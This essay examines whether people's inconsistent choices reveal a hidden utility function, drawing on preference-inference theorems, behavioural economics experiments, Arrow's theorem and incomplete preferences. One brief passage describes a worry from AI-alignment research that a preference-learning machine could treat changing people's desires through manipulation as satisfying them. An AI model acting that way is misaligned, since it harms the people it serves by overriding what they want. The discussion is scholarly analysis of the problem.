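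But the chess computer has a utility function because its programmers gave it one, and nobody did that for Ruth. The fact that some function must exist doesn't help either. Stahl (2014), in *Boundedly-Rational vs. Optimization-Based Behavior*, proves that every well-defined rule of behaviour can be interpreted as optimisation, and concludes that people who optimise don't differ substantively from people who follow rules of thumb. Spiegler (2011), in *But Can't We Get the Same Thing with a Standard Model?*, disagrees. Spiegler examines a model of a market with imperfectly rational consumers and finds that an account with rational consumers can seem to do just as well, but tends to bring "extra baggage" in the form of unwarranted assumptions. People who offer such accounts should therefore face a heavier burden of proof.

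Spiegler's standard is the better one for Ruth. If she always takes the second-largest slice, a utility function can match her choices only by treating the same slice as a different option when a larger one is beside it. This distinction would be worth making if she wanted to avoid looking greedy, because the same desire would predict what she does with the last biscuit or the best chair. If she is only following a habit, the rule that she takes the second-largest slice predicts everything that the function does. Even if a utility function turned out to be the shortest description of her, it might still include her mistakes among the things she wants.

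## Telling mistakes apart from desires

If Ruth accidentally knocks over a glass, we don't conclude that she wanted to break it. Defenders of hidden utility functions can treat her inconsistent choices the same way. On their account, her desires are consistent but she sometimes fails to act on them, so a utility function for her desires should leave those failures out. This answers almost any evidence of inconsistency, but defenders then have to say which choices were failures.

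The woman with the ornaments picks box A over B, B over C, and C over A. Perhaps she really ranks them A, B, C, and made a mistake when she picked C over A. But she may equally well rank them B, C, A and have made a mistake when she picked A over B, or rank them C, A, B and have made a mistake when she picked B over C. Each of these rankings requires one mistake, and the other three possible rankings require two. If we allow any number of mistakes, every ranking fits her choices. If we allow as few as possible, the first three rankings remain, and each puts a different box first.

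### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general this problem is. They were writing for researchers who want AI systems to learn what people want by watching them. Most such systems assume that people act on their desires perfectly, or with random slips. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption and describe a person in two parts. The reward function R gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1, which is higher the more the person wants it. The planner p turns the reward function into behaviour, and it contains all the person's skill, biases and blunders. Together they produce a policy π, the complete rule for what the person does:

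p(R) = π.

An observer sees the policy and has to work out the other two.

Suppose Ruth's policy covers only two situations. When she orders dessert in advance she asks for fruit, and when the trolley comes past she takes cake. Here are five ways to split that policy into a planner and a reward function:

| Planner | Rewards when ordering ahead | Rewards at the trolley |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the highest reward | fruit 1, cake 0 | fruit 0, cake 1 |
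| Always picks the lowest reward | fruit −1, cake 0 | fruit 0, cake −1 |
| Ignores rewards: fruit ahead, cake at the trolley | both 0 | both 0 |
| Picks the highest reward, but grabs any cake in sight | fruit 1, cake 0 | fruit 1, cake 0 |
| Picks the highest reward, but orders fruit ahead to look sensible | fruit 0, cake 1 | fruit 0, cake 1 |

All five rows predict the same desserts. In the first, Ruth always gets what she wants. In the second, she wants the exact opposite and never gets it, and in the third she doesn't want anything. Most people would guess the fourth, in which she wants fruit but gives in to temptation, though the fifth isn't absurd.

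Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any policy, because some planner produces that policy no matter what rewards it receives. More observation can't help, since the result holds even if the observer knows the whole policy. This is a worse problem than the usual difficulty of inferring desires from behaviour. If a person acts perfectly on their desires, an observer who watches them in enough different situations can narrow the reward function down to little more than a choice of scale.

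The ambiguity matters to anyone trying to help. Suppose a friend has to order for Ruth without knowing which of two desserts she wants, and that the right one is worth 1 to her and the wrong one −1. A wrong order leaves her 2 worse off than a right one, the largest loss possible here. If the friend tosses a coin, Ruth's average loss is 1 whichever dessert she wants, and no other method guarantees a smaller one. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general result by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, whatever a helper does, there is some reward function for which the loss is at least half of the worst possible.

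### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

A preference for simplicity rules out utility functions with separate entries for details as trivial as a sneeze, and we might hope that it also rules out the perverse Ruth in the second row. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the planner and the reward function.

Adding a short instruction to apply the planner to the rewards turns any pair that fits Ruth into a description of her policy. So no such pair can be much shorter than the shortest description of her policy. The first three rows of the table are nearly that short, because each consists of her policy plus a few words: she wants exactly what she does, she wants the opposite and always fails, or she wants nothing and acts this way anyway.

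A believable pair seems to need more than that, because it has to contain her policy and also identify which parts of it are mistakes and how bad they are. In a well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. To separate what those people wanted from the influence of the digits, an observer would need to know the size of the effect for each person and each product. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that believable pairs are always longer, but they can't prove it because nobody has a precise definition of "believable". They support the conjecture with evidence that judgements of rationality vary between cultures, between people, and even within one person.

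Their other result doesn't depend on the conjecture. For any pair that fits, reversing both the rewards and the way the planner treats them leaves the policy unchanged and adds little more than two negations to the description. In the fourth row, this gives a Ruth who prefers cake to fruit and whose planner picks whatever she wants least, except that it takes any cake it sees. So we can't use simplicity to determine whether she wants fruit or is trying to avoid it.

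Other measures of simplicity don't do much better. We could measure how long the programs take to run, but a planner that ignores rewards runs about as fast as the policy itself. We could require the planner and the rewards to be about equally complicated, but then someone could use the third row for half of Ruth's life and the first row for the rest. The length of a program also depends on the programming language. The right pair is the shortest in some language, but we would already have to know the right pair to choose that language for that reason.

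### Adding an assumption

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observation alone can't supply the "normative assumptions" an observer needs, meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational. Ruth's dessert choices, for example, fit two such assumptions equally well. If we assume that people's choices in advance reflect what they want better than their choices when tempted, the fourth row beats the fifth. If we assume instead that people know best what they want when it is in front of them, the fifth row wins.

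The online essay *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that when two physical theories will always make the same predictions, we may as well use either. Two accounts of Ruth's desires can also make the same predictions, but they can lead a friend to treat her differently. A friend who believes the account in the fourth row will hide the trolley, while one who believes the account in the fifth will send for it.

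Asking Ruth whether she made a mistake helps only if we assume that people's reports about themselves tend to be true. Her answer is also part of her behaviour, and a planner that ignores rewards could produce the words "I wish I hadn't eaten that" as easily as it takes the cake. Almost everyone makes this assumption, and Armstrong and Mindermann think that such shared assumptions explain why people often agree about what others want and where they go wrong. The theorem applies to human observers too, so those who agree must be relying on something besides the behaviour they have seen.

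The same difficulty arises with manipulation. Suppose an advertiser wears Ruth down until she buys cake every day. We can say that she has acquired a new desire, which she now satisfies, or that she still wants what she always wanted but the advertiser has taken over her planner. Armstrong and Mindermann worry that a machine that learned desires from behaviour might adopt the first description, because changing people could then count as pleasing them.

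Some researchers hope to infer the planner from evolution. Many biases may be sensible shortcuts for a brain with limited time and memory in our ancestors' environment, and if so, we could work out what a person was trying to do. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that this would be extremely hard in practice, and that it assumes people's goals roughly match what evolution selects for, which they don't.

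A better reply is that we can look at more than behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, a poker player who has a full house with three kings and two tens. Only a pair of tens in Bob's hand can beat her, which is unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Instead of folding, Alice calls, which means she matches the bet and they compare hands. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and have taken his confidence as a sign that he holds the tens. Her call fits both reward functions, even though they are exact opposites in this hand.

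However, the two Alices would reach their decision by different steps. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half, while the other estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below a half. If we could follow these steps, we would know which Alice we were dealing with. Armstrong and Mindermann caution that this works only if we know that some part of the process really stands for her chance of winning, and the parts of a brain aren't labelled with what they stand for.

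This reply succeeds against the theorem, which concerns what can be learned from behaviour alone, but it doesn't show that a person has a single hidden utility function. Someone who looked inside Ruth's head for her reward function might find one, several, or a process in which nothing corresponds to a reward.

### Ranking only what people never reverse

Economists face this problem in practice when they ask whether a policy makes people better off. They have usually judged this by what people choose, but inconsistent people choose different things on different occasions. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose a way to keep using choices without guessing at the desires behind them. Roughly, they count x as better than y for a person, written x P* y, if the person never chooses y when x is available. If Ruth never takes prunes when fruit or cake is available, then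 fruit and cake both rank above prunes. She sometimes takes fruit when she could have cake, and sometimes cake when she could have fruit, so those two are unranked.

This ranking can't be circular as long as the person would choose something from any set of options they are offered. Suppose x P* y, y P* z and z P* x, and the person is offered all three. They can't choose y because x is available, z because y is available, or x because z is available, so they would choose nothing.

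Suppose the woman with the ornaments takes A when she can have any of the boxes. She then never takes B when A is available, and never takes C when B is available, so A P* B and B P* C. She takes C over A when those are the only two, but A when B is there as well, so neither A nor C ranks above the other. Ranking the boxes this way removes the circle without treating any of her choices as a mistake. But no utility function matches this ranking, because it would have to put A above B and B above C, and therefore A above C, which her choices don't support.

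According to Bernheim and Rangel, no other standard ranks more options without ever overruling a choice. But the more inconsistent someone is, the fewer options this standard ranks. An economist who wants a fuller ranking can leave out choices that seem mistaken. Leaving out Ruth's choice at the trolley puts fruit above cake, while leaving out her advance order does the reverse, so the economist needs a reason for leaving out one and not the other.

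*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) separates three ways a decision could go wrong. People may misunderstand their options, fail to pick the best one by their own standards, or have the wrong standards. Misunderstandings are fairly easy to detect. If Ruth thought the cake was sugar-free, we have a good reason to ignore her choice. Failures to pick the best option are harder to detect. As for wrong standards, Bernheim and colleagues doubt that any evidence could prove that someone who understood everything and chose well by their own standards should have wanted something else.

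### The rational person inside

Many behavioural economists try to reconstruct the preferences a person would have acted on with perfect reasoning. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) calls this preference purification and argues that it relies on a psychologically and philosophically unsound picture of human beings. In this picture, each of us is a rational agent with consistent preferences, "trapped in an outer psychological shell" that distorts what the agent is trying to do. The economist's job is to work out what the agent prefers despite the distortion.

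Purification assumes that a person's preferences will be consistent once her errors are removed, but that is what the defender of hidden utility functions set out to show. Ruth's two desserts show why the assumption may fail. Even if she had a perfect memory, unlimited attention and flawless logic, and knew exactly what the cake contains and what it would do to her weight, she might still want it more when it is in front of her than when it isn't. That craving is not an error of reasoning, so correcting her reasoning may not change it.

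Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. Beck argues that the idea behind purification makes sense if we use the structural notion, and that we needn't suppose there is a rational agent inside anybody. On a natural reading, Ruth's purified preferences are the ones she would have if her attitudes fitted together, whether or not anything in her mind already corresponds to them.

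This is a reasonable defence of purification, but it doesn't show that Ruth has consistent preferences hidden beneath her mistakes. They needn't exist already if they are a standard she could meet. There may also be more than one way to meet it. The woman with the ornaments can remove the circle in her preferences by changing any one of three choices, and nothing in her present preferences need favour one change over the others. Until she makes one, there may be no answer to which box is best for her.

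### Asking people whether they erred

Experimenters can show people their own inconsistencies and see what they do, rather than argue about which choices are mistakes. In 1974 Slovic and Tversky gave people problems like those of Allais and Ellsberg, then showed them written arguments for and against their choices. Few people changed their answers.

That experiment was small and used imaginary gambles. Humphrey and Kruse (2024), in *Who accepts Savage's axiom now?*, repeated the test on Allais's problem with 147 people and real payments. They also found that people still violated the sure-thing principle, Savage's version of independence, after its appeal was explained to them. If these choices are mistakes, people stand by them even after someone has pointed them out.

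Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, got a different result by asking people about the axioms first. They showed 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, rules drawn as patterns of coloured circles, where each circle could stand for any gamble with prizes up to $30. For each rule, participants decided whether to let it choose for them. For example, someone who accepted transitivity and picked A over B and B over C would automatically get A over C. Someone who refused it would make that last choice themselves. They also offered participants the opposite of each rule, such as one that picks C over A after the same two choices. About 85 per cent of participants accepted each of the standard axioms, and about 10 per cent accepted each opposite.

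The participants then made 33 choices between gambles, which Nielsen and Rehbeck had selected to tempt them into breaking the rules. Participants broke rules they had accepted 30 per cent of the time and rules they had refused 24 per cent of the time, a difference small enough to be chance. Finally, they saw each conflict between a rule they had accepted and their choices. They could change the choices, give up the rule, or leave things as they were. In the table, the rest of each row is people who both changed their choices and gave up the rule, or who made changes that still broke it.

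| Rule | Conflicts | Changed the choices to fit | Gave up the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the same way when the same pair comes up again | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Stick to a choice when a rejected option disappears | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Don't switch when a part that two gambles share changes | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
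| Take the gamble with plainly better chances | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |

People mostly reject their own circular preferences, changes of mind, and choices that depend on an option they didn't want. They are much more likely to stand by choices that violate independence. This counts against the view that people would follow expected utility if they made no mistakes, but it fits well with the idea that they have a ranking of some kind.

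The last row shows why we can't take every refusal as a considered judgement. Ninety per cent of participants accepted the rule about plainly better chances, more than accepted any other rule, and it is hard to believe that anyone wants a worse chance of winning money. Yet people corrected violations of it least often. Nielsen and Rehbeck note that the three rules in the lower half of the table all involve mixing gambles, and that people may have found it harder to see how they had broken these rules. Some participants may also have been tired, since they left more conflicts alone towards the end, though that difference too could be due to chance.

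The corrections are also hard to interpret. When participants' choices broke a standard axiom they had accepted, they changed the choices to fit in 47 per cent of cases. They did so in only 20 per cent of cases for the opposite rules, so they weren't simply obeying whatever rule they were shown. But in an online version with 500 people, which tested only independence and its opposite, the rate was 31 per cent for either rule. People who did well on a test of careful thinking were about as likely to give up independence as to change their choices, while people who did badly were twice as likely to change their choices as to give up independence. That isn't what we would expect if careful thought revealed that violations of independence are mistakes.

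Even a sincere correction doesn't prove that the person had a consistent preference before making it. Nielsen and Rehbeck acknowledge that people may want their choices to follow logical principles even though their natural choices don't. One participant wrote that the gambles on which they had broken a rule were "the ones that troubled me most to choose", and that they had switched all of them to match the rule. This person seems to have had no settled preference between those gambles and to have used the rule to form one. If so, a utility function that fits the corrected choices doesn't describe preferences the person had when they first chose.

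### The same errors without risk

Mistakes are easier to identify in a task where everybody wants the same thing. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, built such a task to study the habits that prospect theory describes. People tend to overvalue small chances of winning and undervalue large ones, and do the reverse for losses. They also turn down many favourable gambles in which they could lose money. Economists often take these habits for tastes, which belong in a utility function. If the habits are mistakes, a function that includes them predicts people's choices well but misstates what they want.

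Oprea described each gamble as a set of 100 boxes. In one, 90 boxes held $25 and 10 were empty, and participants would receive the contents of a box opened at random. They showed how much the gamble was worth to them by choosing between it and a series of sure amounts. They also valued a "mirror" of each gamble, which had the same boxes but paid the average of all 100. The mirror of this gamble paid $22.50 for certain. Since it involved no risk, a person's attitude to risk can't justify valuing it at any other amount, and doing so is a mistake if the person prefers more money to less.

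In the main experiment, 184 people recruited online valued 12 gambles and their mirrors, which carried no risk. They made the same errors with both. The pattern of overvaluing and undervaluing was 97 per cent as strong with mirrors as with gambles, on average, and the apparent dislike of losses was about 80 per cent as strong. People whose valuations of gambles were further from the average payout also tended to be further off with mirrors (a correlation of 0.68). Only 14 per cent of participants showed these patterns with gambles but not with mirrors, as a theory of tastes for risk would predict. Oprea concludes that the patterns are largely mistakes that people make because a set of boxes is hard to value.

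Data Colada, a blog about research methods, published a critique based on a reanalysis by Daniel Banki, Robert Walatka, George Wu and the post's author. Three quarters of the participants had made at least one error on the questions checking that they understood the task. Unlike them, the other quarter had a median valuation of the mirrors that was correct and a median valuation of the gambles that followed prospect theory. Of all participants, 21 per cent gave plainly incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10 per cent chance of $25 more than a 90 per cent chance of it. About 3 per cent had done so in earlier studies.

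Confusion can also produce the pattern that prospect theory predicts. Suppose some participants pick a number between $0 and $25 without thinking. Their answers will average about $12.50. That is far too much for a set worth $2.50 and far too little for one worth $22.50, so these people will seem to overvalue small chances and undervalue large ones. They will make this mistake with mirrors as well as gambles, and their errors in the two tasks will be correlated because the same people are careless in both.

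Oprea replied that the findings still hold among people who made no errors if we look at the mean instead of the median. According to Oprea, this group's answers are spread out much like everyone else's and lean clearly towards the errors prospect theory describes, and the critics exaggerate how confused people were. Other experimenters have since asked people to choose between two options instead of naming values. One found that people treated mirrors and gambles almost alike, while Wu found large differences.

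Bernheim and colleagues collected much more data, with over 4,000 participants and 74,000 decisions. They studied people's habit of refusing small gambles that are favourable on average, and their habit of preferring a sure prize to a larger, riskier one but switching to the larger one when both chances of winning fall in the same proportion, which violates independence. When participants understood that the riskless tasks contained no risk, both habits became much weaker in those tasks but stayed strong in the risky ones. This is better evidence than either side had in the earlier dispute, and it suggests that Oprea's results arose in good part because people mistook the riskless tasks for gambles.

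It doesn't follow that the habits are tastes. Bernheim and colleagues also tried counting a choice as doubtful if the person had little confidence in it, and by that test the people who lacked the two habits were the ones making mistakes. They found the test unreliable, because people often said they lacked confidence only because the gamble might not pay off. Checking whether people understood the task was more reliable, but in the riskless tasks it missed a substantial share of the choices that were certainly wrong. So economists can now show that some choices are mistakes, but they can't be sure that a choice that passes their tests shows what the person wants.

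Ruth's dessert is harder to classify than any of these cases. Oprea could mark people's answers right or wrong because everyone wanted more money. Ruth knows what she is eating, and its effect on her weight doesn't surprise her the next day. If she then says that eating the cake was a mistake, we can agree with her only by deciding that what she wants in the morning counts for more than what she wanted at the table.

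## Rival desires within one person

Suppose Ruth correctly understands what the cake is and what it will do to her weight, and she still wants both to eat it and to leave it. Defenders of a hidden utility function say that she hasn't finished adding up two considerations. But she may be using several rankings with no common scale between them, or a ranking that changes between Monday and Friday. She may also not rank the two options at all.

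### Conflict as unfinished addition

The defender who put mixed feelings about abortion down to positive and negative terms was describing a weighted sum. In its simplest form,

u(option) = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …

where s₁ is how well the option satisfies one desire, w₁ is how much that desire counts, and so on for the others. Suppose cake scores 8 for taste and 2 for health, while fruit scores 3 and 6. If both desires have a weight of 1, cake wins by 10 to 9. If health has a weight of 2, fruit wins by 15 to 12. The four scores describe both of Ruth's desires in full, yet they don't determine what she prefers until someone supplies the weights.

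This model explains the feeling of being torn quite well. An option with 9 points for it and 8 against has the same total as one with a single point for it and nothing against, but only the first is likely to leave her feeling torn. The feeling can also outlast the decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives the example of someone who clearly prefers two scoops of vanilla ice cream to one of chocolate, but still feels that the vanilla can't replace the chocolate they gave up. Even someone who agonizes over a choice may be able to rank the options. In the novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a concentration camp makes a mother choose which of her two children will live. She may find the two outcomes exactly equally bad, in which case a utility function can give them the same number.

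Each pair of weights sets an exchange rate, such as how much health Ruth would give up for one more point of taste. The rate depends on the units, so if she scored taste out of 100 instead of 10, its weight would have to be a tenth as large. "Health matters more to me than taste" therefore has no definite meaning until she has fixed what a point of each is. The scores must also measure how much better one dessert is than another. Raising the cake's taste score from 8 to 20 would leave the desserts in the same order for taste, but it could change which one wins overall.

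One way to find the weights is to look for options that Ruth ranks level. Suppose she says that the cake and the fruit are exactly as good as each other. If health has a weight of 1 and taste has a weight of w, then

8w + 2 = 3w + 6,

so w is 0.8 and each dessert has a total of 8.4. A yoghurt that scores 6 for taste and 3.6 for health also comes to 8.4, so she should rank it level with the others. If she prefers it to both, perhaps because she likes a balance, she needs a more complicated formula. This method suits someone with a settled ranking. But it derives the weights from the ranking, so they can't explain how she arrived at it, and if she is torn because she has no ranking yet, the method has nothing to work with.

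The weights may be in Ruth's brain. According to a theory that some neuroscientists held around 2011, three systems assign values to a person's options, and a final step combines the results. One system plans ahead, one relies on what has worked before, and one approaches or avoids things automatically. Their values can conflict. If a rat has learned to press a lever for cheese and someone then poisons the cheese, the system that relies on past results keeps assigning the lever a high value. If the brain combines these values by a fixed rule, it contains weights of a kind, but they are weights for producing behaviour, and Ruth might not endorse them. Some people hoped that the planning system alone would hold a person's real utility function, but Yudkowsky warned that love and friendship might be in the other two.

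People may also make up the weights as they need them. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticise the use of utility functions to represent human values and propose a three-step model of decisions. A person evaluates the options by each value separately, puts the values on a common scale as far as possible, and then decides. The second step depends on the context and may leave some options unranked. Ruth might trade health for taste at one rate at Christmas and at another in January. A utility function would then describe the result of her weighing on one occasion, and she couldn't have used it to reach that result.

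Sometimes people refuse to name a rate at which they would trade one thing they value for another. The philosopher Joseph Raz discusses the indignation most people would feel if someone offered them a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. He thinks that refusing to compare companionship with money is part of what it takes to have that kind of relationship. He doesn't think the indignation shows that companionship is worth more, since people who take the money aren't acting against reason. The philosopher Ruth Chang objects that this makes incomparability depend on which social conventions a person has joined. That is less of a problem for describing one person's preferences, because the person either has joined the convention or hasn't.

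### Three universities in a circle

If Ruth can't supply weights, she might count how many of her criteria favour each option. Suppose that at eighteen she had places at three universities, A, B and C, and ranked them like this:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | A | B | C |
| Cost | B | C | A |
| Town | C | A | B |

Suppose a student is comparing three universities, A, B and C, on teaching, cost and town. A beats B on teaching and town, B beats C on teaching and cost, and C beats A on cost and town. If she always prefers the university that wins on two of the three criteria, she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Her preferences are therefore circular, even though her ranking on each criterion is transitive.

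The mathematician Kenneth May asked 62 college students to choose between three imaginary marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth (*Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, 1954). The students saw the partners in pairs, at different times, and had to pick one from each pair. Seventeen made circular choices, each time picking the partner who was better in two of the three respects.

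Some economists blamed the result on May's refusal to let students say they were indifferent. Students who picked at random would have produced circles about a quarter of the time, which is close to the 17 out of 62 observed, but about half of those circles would have run the other way. All 17 ran in the direction that counting criteria predicts, so some students probably did count criteria. May concluded that utility theory can't reflect people's preferences "even to an approximation" in many economic situations. That is too strong, since 45 of the 62 students made choices that fit a ranking. A later experiment, *Transitive Mate Preferences*, had people choose repeatedly between potential romantic partners. All four transitive models it tested fitted the choices better than the four that allowed circles.

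Counting criteria ignores how much better one option is than another. Suppose Ruth scores the universities out of ten:

| | Teaching | Cost | Town | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 5 | 5 | 19 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 4 | 18 |
| C | 2 | 6 | 6 | 14 |

These scores give the same three rankings as before, but the totals put A above B and B above C. C still beats A on two criteria, by one point each, and loses on teaching by seven.

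In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that majority rule isn't the only method with this problem. He was writing about voters, but we can put criteria in their place. He asked for a procedure that combines several rankings into one and meets these conditions:

- It produces a complete and transitive ranking from any combination of rankings whatever.
- If every criterion ranks X above Y, so does the result.
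- How the result ranks X and Y depends only on how the criteria rank those two.
- No single criterion decides every comparison in which it ranks one option above the other.

No procedure meets all of these conditions when there are three or more options. May took this as a reason to expect circular preferences whenever a person's criteria conflict.

Ruth can still have a complete and transitive ranking, and therefore a utility function, if she gives up one of the theorem's conditions. For example, she could rank the universities by teaching and use the other criteria only to break ties. Or she could give each university three points for coming first on a criterion, two for second and one for third. All three then tie on six points. This method breaks the third condition. If C raised its fees and fell to last place on cost, A would move up to second there and have seven points to B's six,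 although every criterion would still rank A and B as it did before. Ruth could accept this, even though it is an odd reason to prefer A to B.

She could also reject the demand that the procedure handle any combination of rankings. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* explains, the philosopher Susan Hurley argued that this demand makes no sense for moral values, because a moral value can rank given options in only one way, whereas voters can change their minds about the same candidates. But other theorists have proved versions of the theorem for a single combination of rankings. These versions require that if the same criteria favour X over Y as favour Z over W, the overall ranking must order the two pairs the same way. Ruth has a good reason to reject this requirement, because she may let teaching outweigh cost when the teaching is far better but not when it is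 only slightly better.

Some combinations of conflicting desires still give a consistent ranking under majority rule. Suppose Ruth is choosing a holiday of one, two or three weeks. For rest, longer is better; for saving money, shorter is better; for avoiding boredom, two weeks is best, then three. Two weeks beats each alternative by two criteria to one, and three weeks beats one week by the same margin. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority rule always gives a consistent ranking when the number of individual rankings is odd and the options can be put in a line so that each ranking falls away on both sides of its top option.

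The scores out of ten avoid Arrow's result because they include the strength of each desire, which rankings leave out, and because the weights make those strengths comparable. The economist Amartya Sen showed that the impossibility remains if the strengths can be measured but not compared with one another. Economists have long doubted that anyone can compare the strength of two people's desires, but comparing two of one's own seems easier. Ruth may well know that she cares more about saving £5,000 than about a slightly nicer high street. If she can make such comparisons between all her desires, Arrow's theorem doesn't prevent her from having a utility function.

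### Monday's wishes and Friday's

So far Ruth has had all her desires at once. On Monday, though, she fully intends to refuse Friday's cake, and on Friday she eats it. One explanation is that people value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it, and that its value falls steeply at first and more slowly later. A common formula for this, called hyperbolic discounting, is

present value = size of the reward / (1 + k × delay),

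where k measures the person's impatience. Suppose k is 1 when Ruth counts the delay in days. Eating the cake is a reward of 6 on Friday evening. Refusing it is a reward of 10, which comes on Sunday, when she feels well and her clothes fit. On Monday the cake is four days away and is worth 6/5 = 1.2, while refusing is six days away and is worth 10/7, or about 1.43. At the table, the cake is worth 6 and refusing is worth 10/3, or about 3.33.

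| Day | Value of eating the cake | Value of refusing it |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.20 | 1.43 |
| Tuesday | 1.50 | 1.67 |
| Wednesday | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Thursday | 3.00 | 2.50 |
| Friday | 6.00 | 3.33 |

Her preference reverses on Wednesday, although she has learned nothing new about cake. Impatience alone doesn't cause this. If each day of waiting reduced a reward's value by 30 per cent, refusing would always be worth 0.7 × 0.7 × 10 = 4.9 for every 6 that the cake was worth, and she would prefer the cake all week. If the reduction were 20 per cent, refusing would be worth 6.4 for every 6, and she would prefer to refuse all week.

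No single utility function over "eat Friday's cake" and "refuse Friday's cake" can match both Ruth's preference on Monday and her preference on Friday. The obvious fix is to give her a separate utility function for each day. This differs from treating cake on different dates as different options, because both functions are about the same slice of cake.

Dated functions explain some behaviour that would otherwise be puzzling. On Monday, Ruth might pay the restaurant to keep the trolley away from her table on Friday. She would have no reason to do this if she always wanted the cake or never wanted it. The functions are also testable, as long as something connects them. Without a connection, a theorist could fit anyone's behaviour by writing a new function for each day. The formula connects them by making predictions for every day of the week from one value of k and the sizes of two rewards.

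But they leave open what Ruth wants. A friend ordering for her needs to know whether to follow Monday's function or Friday's, and neither function settles which. Combining them brings back the earlier problems. A weighted sum needs a weight for each day, and a majority vote of the five days is tied, with two for the cake, two against and Wednesday undecided. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise the same difficulty for AI systems meant to serve a person's preferences, since it is unclear what that means once those preferences change.

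Many changes of desire over a lifetime don't conflict in this way. If Ruth has always wanted to live in a city at twenty and in the country at sixty, one function can give a high number to a life that contains both. The conflict arises only if at twenty she wants to spend her sixties in the city, and at sixty she doesn't.

### When a pay rise doesn't break the tie

Ruth may also be torn between two options at a single moment and have no underlying ranking of them. In an example from Raz, a person could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be. Chang calls this the small-improvement argument. Raz and Chang use it to discuss which career is better, but theorists had already used a version about preferences in the 1950s.

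Suppose Ruth is choosing between law and music and prefers neither career to the other. If the legal job paid £1,000 a year more, she would prefer it to the original legal job, but she still wouldn't prefer it to music. If she ranked the original legal job and music equally, transitivity would require her to prefer the better-paid job to music. So she doesn't rank them equally either, which means her preferences are incomplete. As with the pyramids and the panda, no utility function can represent them.

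Ignorance about the careers doesn't explain her reaction to the pay rise. Suppose she doesn't know how happy either career would make her, but makes her best guess and maximises expected utility. If the two careers have equal expected utilities, adding £1,000 to one makes her prefer it. If they don't, she already prefers one of them. Anyone who maintains that she ranks the careers must therefore say that she doesn't know her own ranking. That is possible, but a ranking she can't consult does little to explain how she decides.

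Another reply is that "better" is vague, like "bald". Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs won't settle the matter. Perhaps law is better than music, or worse, or equally good, but nothing determines which. The small-improvement argument doesn't rule this out. Broome argues further that vagueness leaves no room for real gaps. If the lawyer's salary rises a pound at a time, law eventually becomes clearly better. If there is a range of salaries at which neither career is better, the top of that range is surely vague. At some salaries there, it is false that music is better and unclear whether law is. But law is then better under Broome's "collapsing principle", so nothing is unclear after all. Since the vagueness is undeniable, he concludes that there can't be such a range and that we have mistaken vagueness for a gap. His argument depends on the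 collapsing principle, to which several philosophers have published counterexamples.

Even if Broome is right, a single utility function still can't capture Ruth's preferences. There are many ways to make a vague preference precise, each with its own utility function, and no fact about her determines which one is hers. She definitely prefers one option to another only if every one of these functions gives it higher utility.

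Chang thinks the two careers are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. Chang compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo using an imagined series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, that runs from Michelangelo down to someone plainly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor, and Chang thinks a small step up in one respect can't make two artists incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too. Parity is as hard to express in a utility function as a gap is, because if two numbers aren't equal, one is larger. But careers that are on a par don't have to leave a gap in anyone's preferences. On the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz's account, two things are on a par if it would be reasonable to prefer either one. Ruth could then prefer music, and her preferences could be complete.

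### Several functions that must agree

Von Neumann and Morgenstern noted in 1944 that people might be unable to compare some options. They suggested that the theory would then need "a many-dimensional vector concept of utility", but thought this less satisfactory and didn't develop it. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) developed a theory of gambles that doesn't assume a person can compare every pair, though he had to correct two of its theorems by adding stronger assumptions (Aumann 1964). He looked for a single function that gives one gamble a higher expected utility than another whenever the person prefers it, and gives both the same expected utility whenever the person is indifferent between them. The function also ranks gambles the person can't compare, so nobody could tell from the numbers alone which preferences were real.

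Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, in *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom*, avoid this by using a set of functions. For any gambles L and M,

L ≽ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M) for every utility function in the set.

A set of utility functions that represents a person's preferences exists if and only if those preferences satisfy transitivity, independence and a slightly strengthened form of continuity. The proof covers any finite list of prizes and many infinite ones. The set is unique in the sense that any two sets representing the same preferences produce the same collection of functions once we include every function that can be made by stretching, shifting and mixing their members.

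Two functions are enough for Ruth's careers. Roughly speaking, u reflects her interest in money and security, and v her interest in art.

| Option | u | v |
|---|---|---|
| Law with £1,000 more | 7 | 4 |
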